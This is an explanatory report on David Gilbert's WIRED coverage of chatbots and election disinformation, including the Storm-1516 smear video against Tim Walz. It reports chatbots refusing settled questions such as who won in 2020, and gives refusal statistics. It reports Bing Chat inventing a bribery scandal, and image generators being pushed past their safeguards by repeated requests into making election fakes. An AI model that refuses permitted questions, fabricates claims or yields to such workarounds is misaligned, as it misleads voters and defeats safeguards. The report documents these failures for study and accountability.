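# David Gilbert's reporting on deepfakes and AI content in the 2024 elections

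## Who is David Gilbert, and which election stories are his?

David Gilbert covers disinformation and online extremism from Ireland for the American technology magazine WIRED. Around the 2024 elections, he reported that Microsoft's chatbot gave false answers about elections, and later that Microsoft's and Google's chatbots would not name the winner of the 2020 American presidential election. He also reported on a Russia-linked campaign of false claims, some in faked videos, against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

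Gilbert came to WIRED from Vice, where he was a senior reporter and had worked since September 2016. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, announced the move and said he had previously been European technology editor and UK technology editor at the International Business Times, and news editor at TrustedReviews. He has a bachelor's degree from University College Cork. *The Rise of the Far-Right in Ireland*, a segment on the Irish radio station Newstalk on 2 December 2023, introduced him as WIRED's reporter on disinformation and online extremism.

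Much of Gilbert's reporting is about the United States, which he covers from across the Atlantic. He appeared live from Ireland on OnePitch's podcast *Coffee with a Journalist* on 4 March (OnePitch, 2025). The episode summary describes his specialty as how political movements use extremism and disinformation to influence society, and mentions both advantages and difficulties of covering American politics from abroad.

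Discussing the Dublin riots of November 2023, Gilbert told Newstalk (2023) that Keith O'Brien, an Irish far-right figure who uses the name Keith Woods online, had befriended prominent members of the American far right and Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X. By Gilbert's account, O'Brien blamed the riots on a government that had ignored complaints about immigration. Musk turned to O'Brien for information and posted about the riots, and other large accounts on X followed. Gilbert complained that Americans were now discussing Ireland "in terms that show they really don't know what they're talking about". The Walz story spread in a similar way, from a little-known source to a mass audience through a few well-followed accounts.

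AI was one of several subjects in this work. The New York public radio station WNYC lists his appearances under *David Gilbert*. He spoke there about disinformation on the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023, conspiracy theories around the aircraft maker Boeing in March 2024, and the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024.

### Why 2024 looked like the first "AI election"

WIRED went into the election year with a new politics team. Katie Drummond became the magazine's global editorial director in 2023 and, according to AP, decided that with a presidential election coming, WIRED needed reporters to cover how technology and politics intersect.

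Interest in AI's role in the 2024 elections came partly from the number of elections that year. Elliott (2024), in *How AI is Impacting Elections Around the World*, reported that more than 60 countries were voting, and the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN, 2024) put the number of people voting at two billion. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, had also only recently become available to the public. Microsoft, for instance, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The 2024 American campaign was the first with wide public access to such tools, according to Tuquero (2024) in *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

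Two incidents gave people specific reasons to worry about AI in elections. In late 2023 an audio recording circulated in Slovakia in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the coming vote. The recording was a deepfake, which is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. The party lost in an upset days later, though nobody can say with confidence how much the recording contributed. Then voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in an artificial voice that resembled President Joe Biden's. Within days the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcast services, banned AI-generated voices in such calls. Tuquero writes that sixteen states passed laws on AI.

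In its review of the year's elections, the Munich Security Conference recalls that Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, likened AI-enabled disinformation to an "atomic bomb", and that leaders of technology companies publicly expressed worry about their own products. US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign operations that were already experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

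The alarm rested on more than one prediction. Researchers expected AI to make fakes better. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a report by a company that studies online networks, recalls a general expectation that campaigns would become more sophisticated and could deceive audiences, especially around elections. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* also listed speed and lower cost among the likely gains for anyone running a campaign of deception. If propagandists only produced crude fakes faster than before, the prediction about cost would hold but the one about persuasion would not, and people who spoke of an atomic bomb were thinking of persuasion. By the end of the year, Time's *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections* called the effects modest.

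### Fakes, errors and evasions

Much misleading election material consists of cheap fakes, which people make without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. In the first weeks of the Israel-Hamas war, Poynter (2023), the American journalism institute, reported that the vast majority of the images and videos debunked by fact-checkers were real footage from other countries, such as Syria or Turkey, or from earlier fighting, and that generative AI had played only a small part. Relabelling a clip costs almost nothing, so using AI can't be much cheaper.

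Deepfakes can also do damage simply because they are possible. Brookings warned that people might dismiss authentic material as AI-made to escape awkward questions, especially in a real scandal. The benefit a public figure gains by doing this is called the liar's dividend. Poynter's article opens with a similar case, in which a crowdsourced fact-check on X wrongly labelled a graphic image from the war as AI-generated. The label later disappeared. The mistake came from users and no politician is known to have benefited, so it isn't strictly an example of the liar's dividend, but it suggests how easily such doubt could arise without anyone planning it.

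An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to shape opinion, often on behalf of a state. The most important one in Gilbert's reporting is Storm-1516, researchers' name for a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. (Microsoft's analysts label emerging groups with "Storm" and a four-digit number.) Shortly before the American vote, Michigan Public (2024) explained that the group stages videos, then hides their origin by spreading them through online influencers and sham news sites. Researchers at Clemson University have tied the group to the Russian "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 election.

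Some of Storm-1516's videos feature paid actors, and others feature AI-generated people. A video of an actor reading false testimony is a cheap fake by the definition above, however polished it is. The number of videos the group has made therefore doesn't measure how much AI it used, and a video can't be assumed to be a deepfake just because Storm-1516 made it.

A chatbot's mistake, such as a wrong polling date, is not disinformation in the sense used here, because no one is knowingly spreading a falsehood. It could become disinformation if a person who knew the date was wrong spread it. Many outlets use the broader word "misinformation" for false information, whether or not it is spread knowingly. Evasion, where a chatbot refuses to answer a question or deflects it, contains no falsehood, but it leaves a person who asks about a settled fact without an answer.

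### The three stories

What follows rests on other outlets' reports of Gilbert's articles, and it is not a complete list of them.

In the earliest story, dated 15 December 2023, Gilbert reported that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, recently renamed from Bing Chat, was answering political questions with conspiracy theories, fake scandals and outdated information. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports on companies' conduct, carries an extract under his name, titled *Microsoft's AI chatbot allegedly replies to elections questions with misinformation* (Gilbert, 2023). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) posted a notice of the article because one of its researchers, Josh A. Goldstein, had commented for it. CSET's *Microsoft’s AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies* (2023) gives the same date.

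The article drew on a systematic study by the research organisations AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, and on questions WIRED put to the chatbot itself. The two organisations had tested the chatbot on three elections held in October 2023, in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. They found that it made up scandals about real politicians and invented polling numbers, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Chatbot produces misinformation about elections*. WIRED asked about the American election, which was then eleven months away, including a question about polling locations.

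On 7 June 2024 Gilbert wrote about chatbots again, reporting that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not say who had won the 2020 American presidential election. The conservative site PJ Media retold the story the next day in *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* (2024), which helps establish the date of his article. The technology site The Decoder gave a shorter version in *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots*. Both accounts describe WIRED's tests or the chatbots' behaviour without mentioning Gilbert, so outside support for his authorship is weaker than for the December article.

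The third story appeared on 21 October 2024, two weeks before the American vote. Gilbert reported that researchers had linked Storm-1516 to false claims of sexual misconduct against Walz. *How Russian propaganda and ordinary Americans build ‘bespoke realities’* (2024), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, supports his authorship by naming him and quoting his description of a group with "a long history of posting fake whistleblower videos". On 22 October, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters that Russian actors had created and amplified the material, according to Axios' *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz* (2024).

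Meduza notes that NBC News had reported on Storm-1516 and its use of AI a few days before Gilbert did. It credits Catherine Belton of The Washington Post with reporting, two days after Gilbert's article, on the role of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer living in Moscow, in spreading the allegations. Several disinformation experts who spoke to WIRED made the link to Storm-1516.

In two of the three stories, outside specialists supplied a central finding, and Gilbert brought it to a general audience with reporting of his own. The third was about chatbots refusing to answer a question, which anyone with a browser could have checked that week by typing the same question.

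### What his colleagues wrote

WIRED's best-known work on AI and the 2024 elections is the WIRED AI Elections Project, which set out to record every use of AI in and around that year's campaigns. Its listing, dated 30 May 2024, names Gilbert's colleague Vittoria Elliott, though readers may easily credit the project to him. According to the episode notes for WIRED's *The AI Porn Episode*, Elliott also wrote WIRED's articles on 2024 as the year of the generative AI election and on the failure of AI-fake detection in the Global South, and Will Knight wrote a piece on OpenAI's tests of how persuasive its models are. Will Bedingfield wrote a 2023 WIRED story on generative AI in the Israel-Hamas war, though Gilbert discussed disinformation about that war on the radio.

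Elliott's project is a collection of cases that others have counted and sorted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* draws on all 78 of them. The cases range from faked statements by candidates to parody and chatbots' wrong answers, so the project covers both of the subjects that Gilbert wrote about. His own articles each follow a single case in depth. They can show that Copilot gave false answers or that a Russian group targeted Walz, but three articles are too few to show how common such things were in 2024.

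Like WIRED, Rest of World, a nonprofit publication about technology outside the West, kept such a log. It launched its 2024 AI Elections Tracker on 16 April, about six weeks before the date on Elliott's listing, and its staff verified each example before reporting it. GIJN presented the tracker as a way to counter the likely focus on the American, British and European votes at the expense of elections elsewhere. All three of Gilbert's stories are about American politics, and the European elections come up only through the study behind the first.

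After the election, Gilbert's reporting shifted along with WIRED's. The magazine drew wide notice in 2025 for its coverage of the Trump administration, especially Musk's efforts to cut the federal workforce. Gilbert was one of nine journalists with a byline on "Inside Elon Musk's 'Digital Coup'", according to the show notes for a Columbia Journalism Review podcast by Megan Greenwell. That article is part of his later political reporting, not his work on AI in elections.

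## What did he report about chatbots and election questions?

In December 2023, Gilbert reported that Microsoft's Copilot was giving wrong answers to election questions. In June 2024, he reported that Copilot and Google's Gemini were refusing to answer them. Between the two stories, both companies had added filters, partly because researchers kept finding errors.

### How a search chatbot answers

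Bing Chat, as Copilot was first called, turned the user's question into a search query and took extracts from the pages it found. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then wrote an answer with numbered sources, whereas an ordinary search engine gives a list of links for the user to read. Microsoft had not published a full account of how the parts worked together, according to *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics study behind Gilbert's first story.

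Either step can fail. The search can bring up a page that is outdated or about something else. Even when the page is accurate, the model doesn't copy from it but writes new text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can change a figure or add a claim that isn't on the page. The numbered sources make this hard to notice because, as AlgorithmWatch pointed out, a source after every sentence suggests that the chatbot took the sentence from there. The Swiss public broadcaster SRF was among the sources for 39% of the incorrect answers, although its own information was correct.

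### The study behind the December 2023 story

Bavaria and Hesse voted on 8 October 2023 and Switzerland on 22 October. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics held a workshop with political scientists, communication researchers and regional journalists to find questions that voters might type. The questions covered how to vote, who was standing, what the polls showed and where the parties stood on particular issues. Some were about a scandal in Bavaria, where the deputy prime minister, Hubert Aiwanger, faced accusations over an antisemitic leaflet from his schooldays. Others asked for a judgment, such as which Swiss politicians are honest, to see whether the chatbot would decline to answer.

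The researchers wrote 3,515 questions in several languages. From 21 August to 2 October 2023, they put the questions to Bing Chat through automated browsers with Swiss or German internet addresses, using the default "Balanced" setting and no user history. Bing's checks against automated visitors interrupted them so often that they got through only 867 of the questions, but they asked many of these repeatedly and collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen people then classified 1,374 of the answers.

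An answer with even one factual error went in the error category. An answer without errors counted as evasive if the chatbot refused to answer, addressed a related question instead, challenged the question, or warned that the information might be incomplete or out of date. The rest counted as accurate. In total, 420 answers (31%) contained an error, 538 (39%) were evasive and 416 (30%) were accurate. The evasion figure is higher than a count of refusals alone would be, and it includes answers with caveats that may still have been useful.

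Results differed a good deal by language:

| Language of the question | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |

The chatbot did best in English, although English is not an official language in any of the three places. Part of the gap between languages may come from differences between the elections, because the researchers asked in French only about Switzerland, where the chatbot had particular trouble matching candidates to parties and cantons.

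Bing Chat could also answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. The researchers asked it thirteen times in German who was running in the Hesse election. On 21 August it named Volker Bouffier, who had retired from politics more than a year earlier, as the conservatives' leading candidate. Three days later it gave the correct names, and a week after that it was wrong again. It answered correctly about one time in five and did not improve as election day approached.

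The one-third error rate applies only to this set of questions, not to everything people asked Bing Chat, and in most cases only one person judged each answer. But many of the mistakes were in answers to simple questions about dates, polls and candidates rather than trick questions.

Windows Central's *Unverified election claims from Microsoft's AI Chatbot ignite debate* repeats two examples from WIRED of Copilot's errors about the US election, but there is no error rate. Copilot listed Republicans who had already left the race when asked about candidates, and linked to an article about Vladimir Putin's bid for re-election when asked about polling places. AP's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that election officials and researchers tested five other companies' models at Columbia University in early 2024, and that the models were prone to sending voters to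 polling places that do not exist.

### An invented scandal

The most damaging errors concerned scandals. On 29 September 2023 the researchers asked Bing Chat in German why there were corruption allegations against a particular Swiss member of parliament. Bing Chat accepted the premise that such allegations existed. It answered that the politician had allegedly taken money from a lobby group for pharmaceutical companies, which stood to gain from a change in the law on cannabis-based medicines. It said that an anonymous source had told the media about the payments without producing documents, that the politician firmly denied everything, and that a parliamentary oversight body was still investigating.

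The chatbot had made the affair up. Below the answer it listed five sources, including SRF and the politician's own website, but the SRF article was about a reform of the law on sexual offences and didn't mention bribes. To a reader who didn't follow the link, the answer would have looked much like a cautious news report, including a denial.

Most voters probably don't ask such leading questions, though someone who had heard a rumour might. Bing Chat also never repeated an invented story when the researchers asked a question again, so any one false story was unlikely to reach many people this way.

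Shortly before the Bavarian and Hessian votes, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft's German office six of the questions that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that accurate election information was "essential for democracy", that Bing Chat now drew its answers from the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the answers. It also recommended the stricter "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but left "Balanced" as the default.

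The researchers retested Bing Chat in November, adding 14 questions that Microsoft had not seen. It reported polls more accurately and described the Aiwanger affair correctly. It also refused to recommend Telegram channels for news of the Swiss election, after earlier recommending four, three of them extremist or close to it. But when the researchers asked three times about corruption allegations, it invented a story twice. Its sources included AlgorithmWatch's own press release about Bing Chat's mistakes. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that Microsoft was unable or unwilling to fix the problem. That seems somewhat harsh given the progress on polls and Aiwanger, though the retest was too small to measure overall improvement.

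### Why Copilot and Gemini stopped answering

The two chatbots in Gilbert's June 2024 story refused to give the results of the 2020 presidential election and, according to The Decoder, of other elections in the United States and elsewhere. Google said that Gemini avoided election results worldwide. Microsoft said it would send some election questions to its search engine while it improved Copilot for the 2024 elections. In these explanations, both companies referred to elections in general, and neither questioned Joe Biden's win.

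Much of the pressure on Microsoft and Google to introduce the refusals came from Europe. According to *Chatbots*, a July 2024 audit of the refusals by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, the companies acted after the work on Bing Chat's errors, a test with the Dutch broadcaster Nieuwsuur in which chatbots suggested disinformation as a campaign tactic, and a formal request for information from the European Commission. *Chatbots* also describes how such filters work. A filter separate from the language model checks the user's question and the model's answer, estimates how risky the conversation is, and blocks it above a certain threshold. The company has to choose between a low threshold that blocks harmless questions and a high one that lets more false answers through.

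In May 2024, the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked three chatbots twelve questions on politics, climate and Covid-19. It reported in *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024) that Gemini would not answer the simplest questions and Copilot mixed up the leading candidates.

Whether a wrong answer or a refusal does more harm depends on the question. A wrong polling place could keep someone from voting, and a chatbot can easily send that person to an official website instead. Refusing to say who won in 2020 is harder to defend, because the answer is settled and a chatbot is unlikely to get it wrong. A refusal also fails to correct someone who has heard that the election was stolen. A filter on the whole topic of elections blocks both questions.

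Chatbots also refused election questions unevenly. Romano and colleagues found that Gemini refused 98% of their election questions and Copilot about half of the same sample, while the web version of ChatGPT had no special election filter. For questions on the European elections, Copilot refused 90% in English but only 28% in German. Yet in the 2023 study, Bing Chat had made the most errors in German and the fewest in English. The two studies used different elections and questions, so the comparison is rough, but Microsoft's filter seems to have been strongest in the language where its chatbot made the fewest errors. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) later published the audit, which covered ten languages, as a scholarly paper.

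The filters failed to block some questions even in English. On the evening of the Biden–Trump debate in late June 2024, NBC News asked Copilot whether CNN would delay the broadcast by one or two minutes. Copilot wrongly answered yes and added that the delay might allow editing.

In August 2024 AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots in Germany again, this time with a much larger sample of 107,021 answers about three state elections. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, reported better safeguards in every model except the older GPT-3.5, but still judged the chatbots unreliable. Google objected that the researchers had used Gemini's API rather than the app the public uses, where it said the blocks worked as intended. AlgorithmWatch later reported that its work had substantially improved Copilot's safeguards in German.

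Some of the refusals were still in place in September. A San Diego State University website lists the answers chatbots gave on 13 September 2024 when asked "Was the 2020 election stolen from Trump?" from one liberal and one conservative household. Gemini refused both. Copilot told the liberal household that there was no evidence of a stolen election, but told the conservative one that elections were beyond its training. ChatGPT and Meta AI told both that the election was not stolen or that no credible evidence supported the claim. Each household made only one attempt, so the difference in Copilot's replies could easily be chance, and nothing shows that it depended on politics. The question also differs slightly from the one in Gilbert's story. Still, ChatGPT and Meta AI answered correctly, so refusing was not the only safe option.

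### Chatbots and election claims in 2026

Gemini had avoided almost all election questions, but it later began answering them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation and extremism, found that Gemini gave hedged or ambiguous replies to only 18% of misleading claims. No model endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time.

Chatbots had also become better at challenging a false premise, which Bing Chat had failed to do with the Swiss politician. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them corrected the premise.

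From February to August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how six chatbots responded to American election conspiracy theories. Its researchers drew on the profiles and posts of real election deniers and presented the chatbots with claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six rejected the claims, even under repeated pressure. This surprised Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study and had expected the chatbots to give in because they tend to flatter users. Norden said in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), that they often praised the user's patriotism and then presented the facts anyway.

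The details were less reliable. One response in three contained a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker could not rig an election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The share of faulty answers looks similar to 2023's, but an error in a sound rebuttal is less serious than an invented bribe. Norden also noted that most election conspiracy theories repeat old themes, which may be why chatbots handle them well, but a new rumour about a particular candidate would be harder to handle.

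Chatbots had mixed results on other election questions. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The States United Democracy Center (2026) collected nearly 1,000 answers to practical questions, such as how to register, from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. It found that the tools improved between its two rounds of tests but sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

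The Brennan Center's results were much worse for images than for text. Every tool it tried produced convincing false material, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a raid on a voter registration drive. A second request often got around the safeguards. One version of ChatGPT would create a Homeland Security memo only if it was labeled as fictional, but a faster version then removed the label. Runway, an image and video generator, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary letters, but Gemini put the ballots back.

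When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots, most could not recognise them, even those they had made themselves. Some described an AI-made image as a real photograph and credited it to a real person. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) had already found that three leading chatbots failed to identify unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's Sora as AI-generated in 78 to 95% of prompts. Since 2 August 2026, a California law has required companies to put digital labels in AI-generated images, but most chatbots don't look for them, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). Norden named Gemini as an exception.

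In October the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake* that only OpenAI had clearly improved. Its ChatGPT now answered requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

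### Were voters misled?

All of these tests measured what chatbots produced. In the 2023 study, automated browsers submitted the questions and researchers read the replies, so voters may never have seen the invented bribe. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics thought such a story would very likely change a reader's opinion of the candidate. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The warnings about nonexistent polling places also describe a risk, and the tests did not identify anyone who went to the wrong place.

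Wrong chatbot answers about elections could now affect more people. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and about four in ten used them to look for information. Those figures don't show how many people asked about an election, got a wrong answer and believed it, or whether it changed anyone's vote.

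Finding that out requires experiments on people. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) designed one to test whether AI-written articles or chatbot conversations can prepare people to resist false election claims. A similar study of harm would give some participants a chatbot's wrong answer and others a correct one, then compare what they believed and whether they checked the answer.

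## What did the fake Tim Walz video show about Russian operations and platforms?

Gilbert's 21 October 2024 story followed more than two weeks of false claims about Walz, who had taught at a high school in Mankato, Minnesota, before entering politics. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* counted at least four separate claims, and researchers connected only some of them to Russia.

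| Date in 2024 | Claim | Where it appeared | Link to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October | An anonymous man said Walz had abused him when he was an exchange student in 2004–05 | Livestream on the video site Rumble | John Mark Dougan, the former Florida officer living in Moscow, was the interviewer |
| 12 October | Walz may have behaved improperly with students on trips to China | Rumble video on an X account | None found |
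| 13 October | Supposed emails accused Walz of misconduct with a minor in 1995 | Screenshots on an X account called "Black Insurrectionist" | None found |
| 16 October | A man calling himself Matthew Metro said Walz had assaulted him in 1997 | Video on an X account in Metro's name | Resembled earlier Storm-1516 videos |

The livestream claim failed basic checks. Dougan said he had the man's American visa and a certificate from the exchange programme. CBS News found that the birth date on the visa did not match the age the man had given and the certificate had the wrong logo. The State Department had no record of any student from Kazakhstan on that programme in the Mankato area between 2000 and 2020. The emails of 13 October also looked doctored. One image seemed to show a cursor in the text, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. intel officials say Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz*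 (2024).

The video of 16 October was more convincing because Matthew Metro is a real person who attended the school while Walz worked there. The Washington Post's *Viral video attack on Tim Walz features fake former student* (2024) reports that journalists found him in Hawaii, where he showed them his driving licence. He did not look like the man in the video and said he had never met Walz. Whoever wrote the script mixed facts about his life with inventions, apparently after researching him online.

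The account in Metro's name posted the four-minute video just after noon. It attracted little attention until an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory repackaged it several hours later. Other accounts with large followings then shared it on X, and it also appeared on Rumble, Truth Social and Gettr. Many Trump supporters found the story credible because the accuser was identified by name and school. Other users compared the man in the video with yearbook photographs and concluded that he was an impostor.

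Gilbert's article and the Post's interview with Metro both appeared on 21 October. The next day, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, blamed Russia for the video.

### From an invented witness to a real audience

A Storm-1516 campaign begins with a faked primary source, such as a recording, photograph or document, according to NBC News, as cited in Security Boulevard's *Russian Disinformation Group Behind Bogus Walz Conspiracy*. In a video from earlier in 2024, an actor falsely claimed to be the victim of a hit-and-run caused by Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate. The Walz video went further by giving its witness a real person's identity.

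The group then needs to publish the material somewhere with no visible connection to Russia. It published the hit-and-run story on the website of a nonexistent San Francisco television station. The account that posted the Metro video dated from October 2023 and had mostly shared content about dogs, so it would have looked like an ordinary person's account.

After that, influencers and news sites repeat the story, and each repetition puts more distance between the audience and the original source. Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, the research centre that discovered the group, calls this "narrative laundering". Finally, partisans with real followings spread the story because it suits them, perhaps without knowing where it came from. The Post got no reply from whoever ran the QAnon account, so it is unclear whether someone gave that person the clip or they came across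 it themselves.

According to the progressive news site Raw Story, which summarised Gilbert's article, WIRED reported that JD Vance, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, had repeated at least one of the group's false stories. Microsoft found that two of the group's videos about Harris's campaign had each drawn millions of views. NBC News had counted at least 50 of the group's false stories since the autumn of 2023, so the group can reach a large audience even if most of its stories fail.

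Two of the four claims about Walz had no known Russian source, which suggests that the method depends little on Russia in its later stages. American accounts were already making up or passing on similar stories, and the people who saw the Metro video had been reading accusations against Walz for over a week when it appeared.

### The case for blaming Russia

Linvill supplied most of the public evidence. He told CBS News that at least two of the claims seemed to come directly from Storm-1516. He called Dougan's role in the livestream "basically a neon sign", and the Metro video had a supposed victim speaking to the camera about sexual misconduct, a favourite theme of the group. He told WIRED there was "little doubt" about the video's link to Storm-1516. He also made the link in an email to the French news agency AFP, describing the video as part of a campaign his team had first made public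 in December 2023.

These are good reasons for suspicion, but most rest on resemblance, and another group could copy the style. Linvill even suggested that Russia wanted people to know it was responsible. If so, articles exposing the operation gave it some of the publicity it wanted. But the suggestion is a guess about motive, and it fits poorly with the group's efforts to hide its tracks.

The ODNI had intelligence that outside researchers lacked. An official anonymously told reporters that analysts had found clues linking the material to Russian operations, but did not make the underlying evidence public. Klepper (2024), in *Russia is behind viral disinformation targeting Walz, intelligence official says*, describes the official's statement as the first federal confirmation of what researchers had already concluded. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the "Russian government" had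 created the video, but quoted an ODNI statement blaming "Russian influence actors", a looser term that could include contractors.

Some coverage also conflated the claims. Axios described the email screenshots and then reported that WIRED's experts had connected "the posts" to Storm-1516, but CBS News found that researchers had not tied the account behind the screenshots to Russia. The ODNI said that Russian actors "created and amplified" content about Walz, but that wording does not distinguish the posts they created from those they only helped to spread.

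Later research has strengthened the case against the group as a whole. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, adds technical evidence, including web infrastructure, linking Storm-1516 to the "troll factory" of 2016 and the wider network that Yevgeny Prigozhin once led. It also notes that the operation has been publicly attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Researchers have now found Storm-1516 interfering in elections in Moldova, Armenia, France and Germany as well as the United States.

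### Was the video made with AI?

Russia was behind the video, but how it was made is less clear. According to Raw Story, WIRED ran the clip through "several deepfake detector tools" and reported that it was AI-generated. Axios and Security Boulevard also called it a deepfake. Federal officials were more careful and mentioned only "several indicators of manipulation".

Most of the specialists who examined the video for other outlets disagreed with WIRED. Hany Farid, then a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Post that it was probably a cheap fake, with one man pretending to be another. His team's detection tool found no sign of generative AI, and he attributed the distortions around the mouth to compression, which discards detail to make a video file smaller. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo said his students' analyses had reached a similar conclusion. Oren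 Etzioni, the founder of the detection nonprofit TrueMedia, thought the images were real but found significant evidence that someone had altered the audio.

Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, asked Farid and Andrew Lensen, a lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, whether the video was a deepfake. Lensen thought it probably was, because teeth merged between frames, the framing jumped suddenly and the eyebrows moved at the wrong moments, but he warned that the low resolution made it hard to be sure. Farid tested the voice, face and lip movements separately. He found minor evidence of AI in the voice and none in the face or lip movements.

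A detector of this kind is a program trained on many examples of real and AI-made media. It gives a score based on statistical traces that distinguish the two. Compression can erase those traces or create similar ones, and a tool may miss media from a generator whose output was not among its training examples. Several tools can also make the same mistake if they were trained on similar material, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

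Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when most of the videos it checks are real. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-made videos and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. In a batch of 100 AI-made videos and 900 real ones, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

A detector also can't determine whether an accusation is true, who paid for a video or whether the speaker is using his own name. Even a perfect detector would not flag footage of an actor telling lies, because the footage is real. Comparison with the real Metro's face exposed the Metro video.

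Two years later, Linvill gave a more definite answer. *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026) reprinted a fact-check in which he said that Storm-1516 had used a paid actor from West Africa to attack Walz. Given this and Farid's and Lyu's analyses, the video was most likely a cheap fake, perhaps with some audio processing. WIRED's article probably identified the video's makers correctly but was mistaken about how they made it.

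### What X did about it

The QAnon account's post had more than 4.3 million views before it disappeared, according to WIRED. The Post, using archived copies, counted more than 5.4 million in 22 hours. The figures may differ because the two outlets used copies saved at different times. View counts on X don't measure how many people watched the full four-minute video or believed it.

X's rules prohibited sharing "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context media" that might deceive people and cause harm. According to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk’s X Is Under Scrutiny for Disinformation Targeting Kamala Harris*, the policy reserved removal for "high-severity violations" and provided for labels in other cases. The rule applied whether or not AI was used, so X did not need to wait for experts to agree on whether the Metro video was a deepfake.

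X eventually labeled the video as manipulated, and The Washington Times saw the label on 22 October. By then the video had been online for six days and the most popular post was gone, although neither the Post nor Michigan Public identifies who deleted it. Other copies stayed up. X did not answer questions from the Post or CBS News, so its reasons for labeling the video instead of removing it are unknown.

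X had handled a manipulated video of Harris in much the same way in August 2024. Trump had shared on Truth Social a doctored clip of her remarks about Americans freed from Russian prisons, and an account that copies his posts reposted it on X. About 24 hours after Mother Jones asked about the clip, X labelled it "manipulated media" but left it online. It had more than 764,000 views by the following day.

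On 26 July, X's owner, Musk, posted a video with fake audio in which Harris seemed to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". It was still on his account in early August, with more than 134 million views, about 25 times the Post's figure for the Metro video. Musk had endorsed Trump, which gave critics a reason to doubt that X would enforce its rules fairly. But all three videos targeted Democrats, so they don't show whether X treated fakes about Republicans differently.

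### The same story in Texas, two years later

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted videos of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. The man accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012 at a middle school in San Antonio. As with Walz, the candidate had taught at the school and the supposed accuser was a real former pupil. Lead Stories reached the pupil, Zyon Lewis, by telephone (*Fact Check*, 2026). Lewis said Talarico had been a great teacher and had never behaved improperly. He said someone had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page to make the videos.

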